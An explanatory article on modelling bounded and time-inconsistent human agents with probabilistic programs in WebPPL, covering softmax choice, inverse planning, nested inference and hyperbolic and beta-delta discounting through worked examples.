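# Modelling bounded and time-inconsistent agents with probabilistic programs

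## What a probabilistic program is and why one would describe a person with it

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices as it runs, so two runs may return different results. Over many runs the results settle into stable proportions, and in this way the program defines a probability distribution. The program uses ordinary code, with functions and recursion, instead of the equations a statistician would write.

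Such a program can describe how a person chooses. It contains the person's options, the consequences the person expects from each, and how much the person wants those consequences. Its random result is the option the person takes. Given a record of what the person did, one can use probability theory to infer the wants and beliefs that probably led to those choices. The practical aims are to predict what people will do next and to give them advice that fits what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan explain the method in an online book, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, with chapters dated 2016 to 2019. An "agent" in this field is whoever or whatever makes the choice. The book's examples run in WebPPL, a small language that adds random choice to a part of JavaScript.

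### Three coins

In WebPPL, `flip(0.5)` tosses a fair coin. A program that tosses three coins and returns the first returns heads half the time. Suppose someone looks at the coins and reports that exactly two show heads. How likely is it that the first coin is one of the two?

```
Infer({ model() {
  var first = flip(0.5);
  var second = flip(0.5);
  var third = flip(0.5);
  condition(first + second + third === 2);
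  return first;
}});
```

The `condition` line rules out every run in which the statement inside its brackets is false. `Infer`, the inference operator, takes a whole program and returns the distribution over its results, given the evidence. Three coins can fall in eight equally likely ways. Three of the eight have exactly two heads, and the first coin shows heads in two of those three, so the probability that the first coin shows heads is 2/3.

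Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, describe "guess-and-check", the crudest way for a computer to condition on evidence. The computer runs the program, checks whether the evidence holds, and starts again if it does not. With the coins, three runs in eight pass, so getting an accepted run takes between two and three attempts on average. Evidence that holds in one run out of a million would take a million attempts on average, which is why practical systems use better algorithms. Guess-and-check still matters for theory because a programmer can write it in a few lines of recursion, so any language with random choice and recursion can express conditioning without a new primitive. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum also propose that such a language can express every probabilistic model that a computer could run. They offer this as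 a thesis, like the Church–Turing thesis about ordinary computation, since nobody can prove a claim about every reasonable notion of a computable model. A programmer can therefore model a person's planning, however many steps it has, in the same language as the coins.

Evidence can also be soft. The statement `factor(x)` adds x to the logarithm of a run's weight, which multiplies the weight by e to the power x. If `factor(first + second + third)` replaces the `condition` line, no run drops out, but each head makes a run about 2.7 times as heavy. A run with three tails keeps a weight of 1, and a run with three heads gets about 20. The probability that the first coin shows heads becomes e/(1 + e), about 0.73. Strict conditioning is the extreme case, in which minus infinity is added to the log weight of a failing run.

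### Choosing an action by inference

A decision problem has a few standard parts. A *state* describes what matters about the situation, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. The *transition function* gives the state that follows an action, and *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants a state. In the simplest example from Evans and colleagues, Tom chooses between an Italian and a French restaurant. He cares only about eating pizza, which only the Italian restaurant serves.

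The obvious program tries both actions, compares their utilities and returns the better action. Another method, *planning as inference*, treats the outcome Tom wants as if someone had already observed it, then infers which action led to it. The program draws a restaurant at random, works out what Tom would eat there, conditions on the meal being pizza, and returns the restaurant. In every run that meets this condition, Tom is at the Italian restaurant.

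Strict conditioning fails when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. In a second version of the problem, Tom cares about the quality of the meal. A bad meal has utility −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. A program that conditioned on a spectacular meal would send Tom to the Italian restaurant four times in five, because spectacular meals are four times as common there, even though bad meals are too. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one, so Tom should choose the French restaurant.

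The repair is to replace `condition` with `factor`, and to score each action by its expected utility times a constant α:

C(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

Here C(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and EU(a) is the action's expected utility. This rule is called *softmax choice*. At α = 0 Tom picks at random. At α = 1 he goes to the French restaurant on 89 per cent of evenings, and at α = 10 he would eat Italian on about one evening in a billion. The logarithm of the odds between two actions is always α times the difference in their expected utilities. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) uses this relation in reverse, treating rewards as the log-odds of random preferences, so a modeller doesn't need to specify them separately.

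Softmax appeals to modellers partly because it is easy to calculate with. Psychologists have also tested it on human choices, and researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have widely used it to model human error. A softmax agent chooses almost at random when little is at stake and makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, which is a plausible pattern for people.

Tom makes only one choice. The standard model for a sequence of choices is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a transition function and utilities. In an MDP, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can see the state. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes golf as an MDP. The state comprises the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball, and an action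 is a choice of club and shot. Each shot lowers the utility by one, and difficult shots have less certain results than easy ones.

In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, some of the state is hidden and the agent gets only evidence about it. For example, a visitor to a foreign city faces a POMDP if they can judge a restaurant only by walking up and seeing how busy it is. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state, and conditions it on each new observation. In both MDPs and POMDPs, a good first move depends on the moves that follow, so the agent's program has to call itself.

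### Putting an observer round the agent

So far the programs run forwards, from what Tom wants to what he does. *Inverse planning* runs backwards, from what he does to what he wants. Baker and colleagues compare it to vision. Computer graphics calculates an image from a scene, and vision has to recover the scene from the image. Likewise, planning leads from goals and beliefs to actions, and an observer has to infer the goals and beliefs from the actions. This inference is harder than planning because several explanations usually fit the same actions. In their example, a woman walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Only prior knowledge of what people tend to want can favour one explanation over the other.

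In a probabilistic program, the backward step is a second inference with the first nested inside it. Suppose an observer knows the restaurants but is unsure about Tom's taste. Tom may be cautious, with the utilities given above, or a thrill-seeker who gets a utility of 10 from a spectacular meal and 0 from any other. The observer sees him walk into the French restaurant.

```
var tastes = {
  cautious: { bad: -10, good: 6, spectacular: 8 },
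  thrill:   { bad: 0,   good: 0, spectacular: 10 }
};

// the world
var meal = function(place) {
  var ps = (place === 'italian') ? [0.2, 0.6, 0.2]
                                 : [0.05, 0.9, 0.05];
  return categorical({ ps: ps, vs: ['bad', 'good', 'spectacular'] });
};

// the agent
var tom = function(utility) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var place = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
    var eu = expectation(Infer({ model() {
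      return utility[meal(place)];
    }}));
    factor(1 * eu);                     // alpha = 1
    return place;
  }});
};

// the observer
Infer({ model() {
  var taste = uniformDraw(['cautious', 'thrill']);
  observe(tom(tastes[taste]), 'french');
  return taste;
}});
```

The `observe` line weights each guess about Tom's taste by the probability that a Tom with that taste would do what the real one did. This is Bayes' rule:

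P(taste | choice) ∝ P(choice | taste) × P(taste)

A cautious Tom eats French food with probability 0.89, and a thrill-seeking Tom does so with probability 0.18. An observer who starts from even odds and sees Tom eat French food becomes 83 per cent sure that he is cautious. If Tom makes the same choice on a second evening, the figure rises to 96 per cent.

Every model of this type consists of a world, an agent and an observer. It helps to distinguish them because chance means something different in each. A bad night at the French restaurant is chance in the world, which a sensible agent takes into account. Tom's occasional wrong turn is noise in the agent, set by α. The 17 per cent of doubt left after the first evening reflects the observer's incomplete knowledge and is not a property of the restaurants or of Tom.

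The separation also lets a modeller change one part and leave the others alone. In the program above, Tom works out his expected utilities with the same `meal` function that produces the real dinners, so his beliefs about the restaurants are correct by construction. If the modeller gives him a different function for his private simulation, he holds false beliefs in an unchanged world. The observer calls `tom` to calculate how likely each choice is, so if real people choose in some other way, its conclusions about their tastes will be inaccurate even if its arithmetic is correct.

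### Where the method came from

Inverse planning began in psychology as a theory of how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) treated understanding an action as inverting a model in which agents tend to act rationally, and their 2009 paper built that model from MDPs. The observer in this work represents a person watching someone act. Evans and his co-authors use the same mathematics, but their observer is a tool researchers use to estimate what people want.

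The programming side goes back to Church, a 2008 language built on the Lisp family. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012), a reissue of the original conference paper, treats running a program as drawing a sample, and a *query* as drawing a sample subject to a condition. A query is an ordinary procedure, so one query can sit inside another, which is what modelling an observer who reasons about a reasoning agent requires. The two groups of researchers overlapped early on. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), whose co-authors included Tenenbaum, Goodman and Evans, models how a viewer decides whether one agent is helping another up a hill or getting in its way.

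WebPPL, whose programs run in a web browser, descends from Church. *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2014), an online book that grew out of a summer-school class, designs the language step by step and shows how to build its inference algorithms. Stuhlmüller then wrote the book on agents with Evans, Salvatier and Filan. It uses WebPPL, and much of it concerns a weakness in the earlier models, their account of human error.

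### The smoker who wants to quit

That account added softmax noise to an otherwise optimal plan. Evans and colleagues grant that optimal models can explain a lot of behaviour, since the agent may have any utilities and initial beliefs, and much behaviour that looks irrational follows from a mistaken belief. They also think random error is a reasonable description of people's mistakes in some tasks, such as throwing a ball or locating a distant sound. Their counterexample is Fred, who smokes every day. He has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows what smoking does to his health and, from experience, what the cravings are like.

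Softmax noise cannot plausibly explain why Fred keeps smoking. When an agent chooses between two actions, the softmax rule gives the worse one a probability of at most one half, and exactly one half only when α = 0. If Fred is better off not smoking on each of thirty days, the chance that noise alone makes him smoke on all thirty is at most one in 2^30, or about one in a billion. Even that probability requires α = 0, which would make all his other choices random too, and people who fail to quit smoking do not generally behave that way. An observer who keeps the softmax model must therefore conclude that Fred prefers smoking, but this does not explain why he uses nicotine patches and throws away packets of cigarettes.

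Evans and colleagues note that a POMDP agent changes its beliefs only in response to an observation. Fred's smoking is therefore hard to explain as the result of a brief false belief that a cigarette would be good for him, because a craving changes what he wants at that moment without giving him any new information about the world.

Fred's error is systematic. It is large and recurs, and anyone who knows him could predict it. The same is true of the student who always plans to finish an assignment early and always finishes just before the deadline, and of people who forget a random string of digits or make mistakes in long division. Evans and colleagues model such errors by changing the agent and keeping the rest of the machinery. An agent that discounts delayed outcomes hyperbolically can sincerely plan to quit tomorrow and then smoke when tomorrow comes. Other small changes yield agents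 who plan only a few steps ahead. They call a failing a *bound* when it comes from limited time or memory, which would affect any agent on a large enough problem, and a *bias* when people fail at something that is trivial for a simple computer. They do not treat the distinction as strict, since many psychologists regard biases as a by-product of the shortcuts people use to cope with their bounds.

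## Writing a rational agent as a recursive program

Tom's program models a single choice about dinner. An agent that makes several choices in sequence also has to predict its later choices. The simplest such agent to write is a rational one, which knows how its world works, gives later outcomes the same weight as immediate ones, and makes mistakes only through softmax noise.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, define such an agent with two equations:

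C(a; s) ∝ exp(α × EU_s[a])

EU_s[a] = U(s, a) + E[EU_s′[a′]]

The rule for C is Tom's softmax rule applied in a particular state s. The rule for EU adds the immediate utility, U(s, a), to the expected utility of everything that follows. The transition function T(s, a) supplies the next state s′, the choice rule C supplies the next action a′, and E averages over both.

C and EU are defined in terms of each other, but each cycle of calls moves one step later in time. If the agent takes a fixed number of actions, the recursion ends at the last one, where EU equals U.

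### Two functions that call each other

The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* introduces the recursion with an agent on a line of whole numbers. The agent starts at 0 and takes four actions, each moving it one place left, one place right or nowhere. It gets a utility of 1 for each action it takes at 3 and 0 for each action elsewhere. To get any utility, it must move right with its first three actions so that it takes the fourth at 3.

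```
var alpha = 1;
var transition = function(state, action) { return state + action; };
var utility = function(state, action) { return state === 3 ? 1 : 0; };

// choosing
var act = function(state, timeLeft) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw([-1, 0, 1]);
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility(state, action, timeLeft));
    return action;
  }});
};

// evaluating
var expectedUtility = function(state, action, timeLeft) {
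  var now = utility(state, action);
  if (timeLeft === 1) {
    return now;
  } else {
    return now + expectation(Infer({ model() {
      var nextState = transition(state, action);
      var nextAction = sample(act(nextState, timeLeft - 1));
      return expectedUtility(nextState, nextAction, timeLeft - 1);
    }}));
  }
};

act(0, 4);
```

The `act` function implements the equation for C. It proposes one of the three moves at random, weights it by its expected utility, and returns a distribution over moves. The `expectedUtility` function implements the equation for EU. It looks up the utility of the current step and stops if no time is left. Otherwise it simulates the next state, draws the action the agent would take in that state, and evaluates that action in the same way. `expectation` then averages over all the simulated futures.

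The line that sets `nextAction` contains the agent's model of its own later choices. We can see its effect by setting α = 1 and working backwards from the end. An agent on 2 with two actions left gets 1 if it moves right and 0 otherwise, so it moves right with probability e/(e + 2), or 0.58. One step earlier, on 1, moving right is worth only 0.58, because the agent has a 42 per cent chance of then failing to reach 3. It therefore moves right with probability 0.47. At the start, moving right is worth 0.58 × 0.47, or 0.27, so the agent does so with probability 0.40, not far above the one in three of a random choice. The agent wants to reach 3 as much at the start as at the end, but at the start it expects that its later choices will probably not take it there.

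If the agent wrongly expected to make no mistakes later, it would value the first step at 1 and take it with probability 0.58, a change in behaviour with the same utilities and noise. In the listing, the agent forecasts its later moves correctly because the same function simulates them and produces the real ones. At α = 100, the value the book uses, the agent walks straight to 3, and both forecasts lead to the same behaviour. The book compares sequential choice to a game in which the player has to coordinate with another rational agent, the player's own future self.

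The recursion produces a *policy*, which gives an action for every state the agent might reach, including states it tries to avoid. The book's hiking example shows why an agent needs one. Alice can walk to the eastern peak by a short path along the top of a steep hill or by a longer way round. Reaching the peak has a utility of 10, a fall −10 and each step −0.1. On dry ground she takes the short path. If mud makes her slip sideways on one step in ten, her best first move is up, towards the longer way. To find this move, the program has to compute what she would do on the short path after each possible slip. Softmax noise hardly affects her route, because a fall is so bad that she rarely chooses to step over the edge, even when she walks beside it.

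The program above solves the same subproblems repeatedly unless the programmer caches each result, storing it for reuse. The method also works outside WebPPL. *Sequential Decision Making*, a tutorial for the Python library FlipPy, rebuilds the book's agent with separate functions for the policy, the value of an action and the value of a state. Its agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead and restarts the count after each real step. The agent therefore models its later self as looking less far ahead than it actually will, which is a slight and unintended error.

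### Averaging before weighting

In Tom's program, `expectation` averages over the meals before `factor` weights the restaurant. A shorter program skips the average:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var place = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  factor(utility[meal(place)]);
  return place;
}});
```

It looks like a reasonable simplification, but it changes Tom's behaviour. With expected utilities of 3.2 and 5.3, the original program sends him to the French restaurant 89 per cent of the time. The shorter program draws one meal in each run and weights the run by e to the power of that meal's utility. Adding up the weights gives these totals:

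| Meal (utility) | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (−10) | 0.2 × e^−10 ≈ 0 | 0.05 × e^−10 ≈ 0 |
| Good (6) | 0.6 × e^6 ≈ 242 | 0.9 × e^6 ≈ 363 |
| Spectacular (8) | 0.2 × e^8 ≈ 596 | 0.05 × e^8 ≈ 149 |
| Total | 838 | 512 |

Tom now goes to the French restaurant with probability 512/1,350, or 38 per cent. Bad meals have almost no effect on the result. If a bad meal had a utility of −1,000, perhaps because it put Tom in hospital, he would still go to the Italian restaurant 62 per cent of the time in the shorter program, but almost never in the original.

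Each run of the shorter program contains both a restaurant and a meal, and `factor` reweights the two together. Only 20 per cent of Italian meals are spectacular, but they make up 71 per cent of the weight of the Italian runs. The shorter program therefore models Tom as if he could choose the restaurant and also partly choose how good the meal turns out to be. This mistake is easy to miss because the two programs agree exactly when each action has only one possible outcome, and at any α below about 0.35 the shorter program still gives the French restaurant the higher probability. As α grows, the shorter program approaches the one that conditioned on a spectacular meal, in which Tom chose the Italian restaurant four times in five.

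Researchers in robotics and machine learning know the same effect from *control as inference*, which treats the search for a good policy as a problem of conditioning. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a variable to each time step that marks the step as "optimal" with probability exp(reward), and then conditions on every step being optimal. The weight of a whole sequence of states and actions becomes its probability in the world times the exponential of its total reward. Working backwards from the end gives

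Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where r is the reward, Q the value of an action and V the value of the next state. The ordinary recursion has a plain average, E[V(s′)], in place of log E[exp(V(s′))]. For Tom the exponential version gives the Italian restaurant a value of log 838, or 6.73, and the French one a value of log 512, or 6.24. So a gamble with a one-in-five chance of a bad meal comes out better than a guaranteed good meal, which has a utility of 6. Levine calls such values optimistic: one very good outcome can dominate the sum even when terrible outcomes are likely, and an agent that acts on them seeks out risk.

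His remedy is variational inference, which looks for the best approximation within a restricted family of distributions, here those in which the world behaves as it really does. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes the step as fixing the dynamics and optimising only the policy, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. In Tom's program, `expectation` has the same effect because it averages over meals at their true frequencies before any weighting.

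The repaired version of control as inference still differs from the recursive agent of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman. Levine's V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over actions, so every additional option raises the value of a state. Two equally good actions are worth log 2, or 0.69, more than one. The recursive agent averages over the actions it expects to take, so a second equally good action adds nothing, and a bad one lowers the value because the agent may choose it by mistake. Fitting the two models to the same choices can therefore yield different utilities.

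### Why the inner query has to finish first

The observer's query about Tom's taste contains Tom's choice, which contains a query about the meal. Evidence inside an `Infer` affects only the imagined runs of that `Infer`. Each `Infer` also *normalises* its result, dividing every weight by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

Each agent's weights must be normalised before the observer compares them, because this affects the observer's conclusion. Suppose Tom eats at the French restaurant. A cautious Tom gives that option a weight of e^5.3, about 200, out of a total of 225. A thrill-seeking Tom gives it e^0.5, or 1.65, out of 9. The observer compares the proportions, 0.89 and 0.18, and becomes 83 per cent sure that Tom is cautious. Comparing the raw weights, 200 and 1.65, would make the observer 99 per cent sure.

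Raw weights depend on the size of Tom's utilities as well as on what he chose. If a thrill-seeker got 5 more units of utility from every meal, he would behave as before, since only the differences in utility between his options affect his choices. But the raw weight of his French dinner would rise to 245, and the observer would think the thrill-seeker was the more likely of the two. Normalising removes the effect of the added constant.

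In general, two nested queries can be merged into one only if the inner total is the same in every case the outer query compares. Tom's total depends on his taste, which is what the observer wants to know, so his query can't be merged with the observer's. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) describes normalisation as typically "highly non-compositional", which means that one cannot freely rearrange it with the other steps of a calculation. The paper gives rules for when one can move or merge normalising steps. For instance, normalising the same thing twice is the same as normalising it once.

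### Reasoning about other people

A small change lets the sequential agent play games. The sequential agent calls `act` to simulate its own next action, but in the online book's tic-tac-toe program it calls `act` for the opponent instead, and the players alternate until the game ends.

*Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) uses nested queries to model *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what other people think and want. The book's example from language shows how much the inner normalisation can contribute. Someone plants three seeds and later reports that some have sprouted. The literal meaning fits one, two or three sprouts equally well, but most listeners would conclude that at least one seed has not sprouted.

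The program reaches that conclusion by having the listener model the speaker. The speaker can say that all, some or none of the seeds sprouted, and prefers a sentence that would lead a literal-minded hearer to the truth. If three seeds sprouted, that hearer would assign the truth a probability of 1 after "all" and 1/3 after "some". With α = 2 the weights are 1 and 1/9, so the speaker says "some" only one time in ten. If one or two sprouted, "some" is the only true sentence, so the speaker always uses it. A listener who hears "some" therefore gives three sprouts a probability of 0.1/2.1, or about 5 per cent. This inference depends on normalising the weights over the sentences the speaker could have said. Without normalisation, "some" would have a weight of 1/9 in all three cases and the listener would learn only its literal meaning.

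Agents may also have to reason about each other. In the book's example, Alice and Bob want to meet at one of the two bars in town but have lost their phones. By habit, each goes to the popular bar 55 per cent of the time. The program for Alice draws her bar from her habit and Bob's from a model of Bob, then conditions on the two bars being the same. If that model has Bob follow his habit, Alice goes to the popular bar with probability 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60 per cent.

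But Bob may be thinking about Alice too, so his program calls hers, which calls his. The agent on the line eventually ran out of time, but Alice and Bob have no such limit, so the program would run forever. The book adds a depth counter that falls as the reasoning goes deeper, and at depth zero Bob follows his habit. Each extra layer multiplies the odds of the popular bar by 0.55/0.45. The book's depth of 10 gives twenty such factors, so Alice goes there 98 per cent of the time. Unlike the observer's queries, these could be merged without changing the answer, because the inner total does not depend on which bar Alice is considering. Her 98 per cent is also the probability that twenty strangers with the 55 per cent habit, choosing separately, are in the popular bar, given that they all chose the same one.

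*Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* objects that this Alice is irrational. If meeting Bob is all she wants, and he goes to the popular bar 55 per cent of the time, she should always go there. The program instead conditions on the meeting, as if she knew each time where Bob would be. This is the same mistake as in the restaurant example, with Bob's choice in place of the kitchen's luck. One remedy is to give the meeting a utility and let Alice choose by softmax on expected utility, so that her choice depends on how much she wants to see him, which the original program could not express. Suppose habit adds 0.2 to the popular bar's utility for Alice, and Bob still goes there 55 per cent of the time. If a meeting is worth 10 to her, she goes to the popular bar 77 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 50, more than 99 per cent.

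The depth limit matters more when Alice and Bob want different things. In the paper's simulations, if Bob badly wants to meet Alice and she badly wants to avoid him, each extra layer of reasoning reverses their choice of bar, with growing confidence. The prediction then depends on whether the depth is odd or even, so choosing a depth requires evidence about how far people actually reason. When Alice's and Bob's preferences are weaker, the probabilities settle, and adding or removing a few layers makes little difference.

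## Making the agent time-inconsistent

The recursive agent gives later outcomes the same weight as immediate ones, so it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. To model Fred the smoker, who repeatedly abandons his plans, a programmer makes the weight of an outcome depend on its *delay* d, the number of steps between the present and the outcome. The programmer must then decide whether the agent foresees that its weighting will shift as time passes.

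### Why preferences reverse

Experimenters often ask people whether they prefer $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Most choose the $110, but *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* reports that a significant proportion change their minds on the 30th day, when they could have the $100 immediately.

*Hyperbolic discounting* reproduces this change of mind. It multiplies the utility of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where the constant k sets how impatient the agent is. If k = 1 and a dollar is worth one unit of utility, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. Thirty days earlier, the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or 3.44. The agent prefers the $110 when the $100 is more than nine days away, and the $100 when it is closer than that. An agent with k below 0.1 prefers the $110 at every distance, so hyperbolic discounting doesn't reverse every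 choice.

The agent's preference reverses because a one-day delay reduces an outcome's value proportionally more when the outcome is near. Under 1/(1 + d), an outcome keeps half its value when delayed from today to tomorrow, but 31/32 (about 97 per cent) when delayed from day 30 to day 31. Since $100 is 91 per cent of $110, the agent waits for the larger sum only if an extra day preserves more than 91 per cent of the value.

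*Exponential discounting* weights an outcome d days away by γ^d, so each extra day of delay multiplies its value by γ. With γ = 0.95, the two payments are worth about $21 and $22 from 30 days away, and $100 and $104.50 on the day of the first payment, so the second payment is worth more at both times.

The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that, in continuous time, exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces a reversal. Lattimore and Hutter proved the same for discrete steps in 2014. In the discrete case, if a discount curve preserves different fractions of value per step at two delays, the agent will reverse its preference between two payments one step apart whose ratio lies between those fractions. It will prefer one when the pair is near and the other when the pair is far off. Only a constant fraction, which gives an exponential curve, rules this out. Economists call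 this condition *stationarity*, which means that adding the same delay to both options should not change which one a person prefers. Columbia University's *Time Preferences* treats time inconsistency as a violation of this axiom.

### The delay as an argument

Evans and colleagues add the delay to both equations of the recursive agent:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU_s,d[a])

EU_s,d[a] = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU_s′,d+1[a′]]

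A *Naive* agent draws the forecast of its next action, a′, from C(s′, d + 1), and so assumes that its later self will weight outcomes as it does now. A *Sophisticated* agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0), because its later self will treat that moment as the present.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example small enough to work by hand. An agent can buy a gym membership, which has a utility of −1, or go home. At the gym it can exercise, which has a utility of −16, or go home. If it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later, which have a utility of 30. Going home has a utility of 0 and ends the episode.

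```
// the world
var choices = {
  start: ['buy', 'go home'],
  gym: ['exercise', 'go home'],
  afterwards: ['enjoy']
};
var utility = { buy: -1, exercise: -16, enjoy: 30, 'go home': 0 };
var next = { buy: 'gym', exercise: 'afterwards',
             enjoy: 'end', 'go home': 'end' };

// the agent
var alpha = 1;
var k = 1;
var naive = true;

var act = function(state, delay) {
  return Infer({ model() {
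    var action = uniformDraw(choices[state]);
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility(state, action, delay));
    return action;
  }});
};

var expectedUtility = function(state, action, delay) {
  var now = utility[action] / (1 + k * delay);
  var nextState = next[action];
  if (nextState === 'end') {
    return now;
  } else {
    return now + expectation(Infer({ model() {
      var imaginedDelay = naive ? delay + 1 : 0;
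      var nextAction = sample(act(nextState, imaginedDelay));
      return expectedUtility(nextState, nextAction, delay + 1);
    }}));
  }
};

act('start', 0);
```

The two types differ only in `imaginedDelay`, which sets the weights the agent uses to predict its next choice. The `delay + 1` in the line below the prediction sets how much the agent cares now about what follows from that choice. A Sophisticated agent therefore predicts its later choice with the later self's weights and judges the result with its current weights. Passing 0 in both places would remove discounting, because every outcome would count in full.

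Real choices always use a delay of 0, as in the last line, because the agent acts on them immediately. Larger delays occur only when the agent simulates its future, so an observer can compute the probability of a real action without keeping track of them.

### Buying a gym membership

With k = 1, the value of exercising depends on where the agent stands:

| | From the start | From the gym |
|---|---|---|
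| Buying (−1) | −1 | already paid |
| Exercising (−16) | −8 | −16 |
| Enjoying the benefits (30) | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 1 | −1 |

Suppose there is no softmax noise. The Naive agent expects to carry out a plan worth 1, so it buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, so it goes home. The Sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home too. Buying would cost it 1 and bring nothing, so it never buys.

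Skalse and Abate also define a *resolute* agent, which keeps the weights it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises. A programmer would write one by passing `act` the number of steps since the start, instead of 0, for each real choice. The Naive agent, in effect, wrongly expects to be resolute.

The Sophisticated agent still doesn't exercise here, and only saves the price of a membership it wouldn't use. But it has a reason to *pre-commit*, which means restricting its own later options. If a friend offered at the start to make sure that it exercised, the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of utility for this help. A Naive agent would give up nothing, since it expects to exercise anyway.

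At α = 1, both types exercise with probability 0.27 once they are at the gym, because both then choose between −1 and 0. They differ in what they predict at the start, when they value exercising and its benefits together at −8 + 10, or 2. The Naive agent predicts that it will exercise with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. It therefore values buying at −1 + 0.88 × 2, or 0.76, and buys with probability 0.68. The Sophisticated agent correctly predicts 0.27, values buying at −0.46 and buys with probability 0.39.

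As a result, the Naive agent exercises more often overall, in 18 per cent of runs compared with 10 per cent, but it also pays for an unused membership in half of all runs.

### A detour round temptation

In the gym example, the Sophisticated agent can only decline to start. In other cases, it can choose a route that avoids temptation. On a street map in the online book, an agent can reach one donut shop in four moves. The shortest route to a salad bar takes seven moves but passes a second donut shop. A nine-move route to the salad bar avoids both shops.

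Each restaurant gives the agent one utility when it eats and another one step later. Suppose a donut gives 10 and then −10, a salad gives −10 and then 20, walking has zero utility, and k = 1. At the start, the salad by the short route is worth −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97, and the nearest donut is worth 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33, so the Naive agent sets off for the salad. When the agent is one move from the second donut shop and three moves from the salad, the donut is worth 1.67 and the salad 1.5, so the agent eats the donut.

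No time-consistent agent without noise would do this, because it would have gone to the nearer shop if it preferred donuts and kept walking if it preferred salad. The Sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes the nine-move route, which it values at 0.82. If someone closed that route, it would go straight to the nearer donut shop, because it would expect to end up with a donut anyway. Evans and colleagues add that it would take the short route if the salad were good enough that it expected to resist the donut. With these numbers, raising the salad's later utility from 20 to 21 is enough to change its route.

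### Hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting

Many economists use a simpler curve, *beta-delta* or *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) traces it to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). An immediate outcome has a weight of 1, and an outcome at a delay of d ≥ 1 has a weight of βδ^d. The constant δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and β, which is below 1, further reduces the weight of every delayed outcome. In the program, only the line that computes `now` has to change.

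In *Behavioral Economics*, Bushong (2025) uses a task that a person must do on day one, two or three, at a cost of 3, 5 or 8 respectively, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. On day one, a Naive person compares a cost of 3 now with tomorrow's cost of 5, which feels like 2.5, and puts the task off. On day two, they compare 5 now with 8 tomorrow, which feels like 4, so they put it off again and do it on day three at a cost of 8. A Sophisticated person knows on day one that waiting would mean doing the task on day three. That cost of 8 feels like 4, so they do the task at once for 3.

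The two curves differ in when a preference reverses. Under 1/(1 + d), the agent offered $100 or $110 switches to the $100 nine days before it is available. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, it prefers the $110 until the day the $100 is available. Between two future dates β cancels out, so a Naive beta-delta agent expects its later self to discount exponentially. PyLCM's *Beta-Delta (Quasi-Hyperbolic) Discounting*, a guide to a library for economic models, therefore uses separate functions for solving the agent's problem and for simulating what it does, just as the WebPPL program separates imagined choices from real ones. Another library, respy, also supports a completely naive beta-delta agent.

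Beta-delta discounting is also easier to analyse mathematically. Earlier work derived formulas for how such agents progress through a task and used them to design interventions, but only for δ = 1. *Delta Matters*, by Akagi and Kurashima, removes that restriction.

Either curve may misdescribe why people choose as they do. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether the hyperbolic pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth. The pattern grew stronger when they made the problems more complex, and it appeared almost unchanged in tasks with similar calculations but no delay. A fitted k may therefore partly measure difficulty with the calculation. This matters for models like the gym example, where the agent is supposed to be really tempted to go home.

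### Agents who partly know themselves

The Naive and Sophisticated agents are extremes. O'Donoghue and Rabin also describe *partial naivety*, in which a person knows about their bias but underestimates it. A partially naive agent has a true β and a believed value, β̂, between β and 1. It uses β̂ to predict its later choices and β to make its actual choices. The agent is Sophisticated if β̂ = β and Naive if β̂ = 1.

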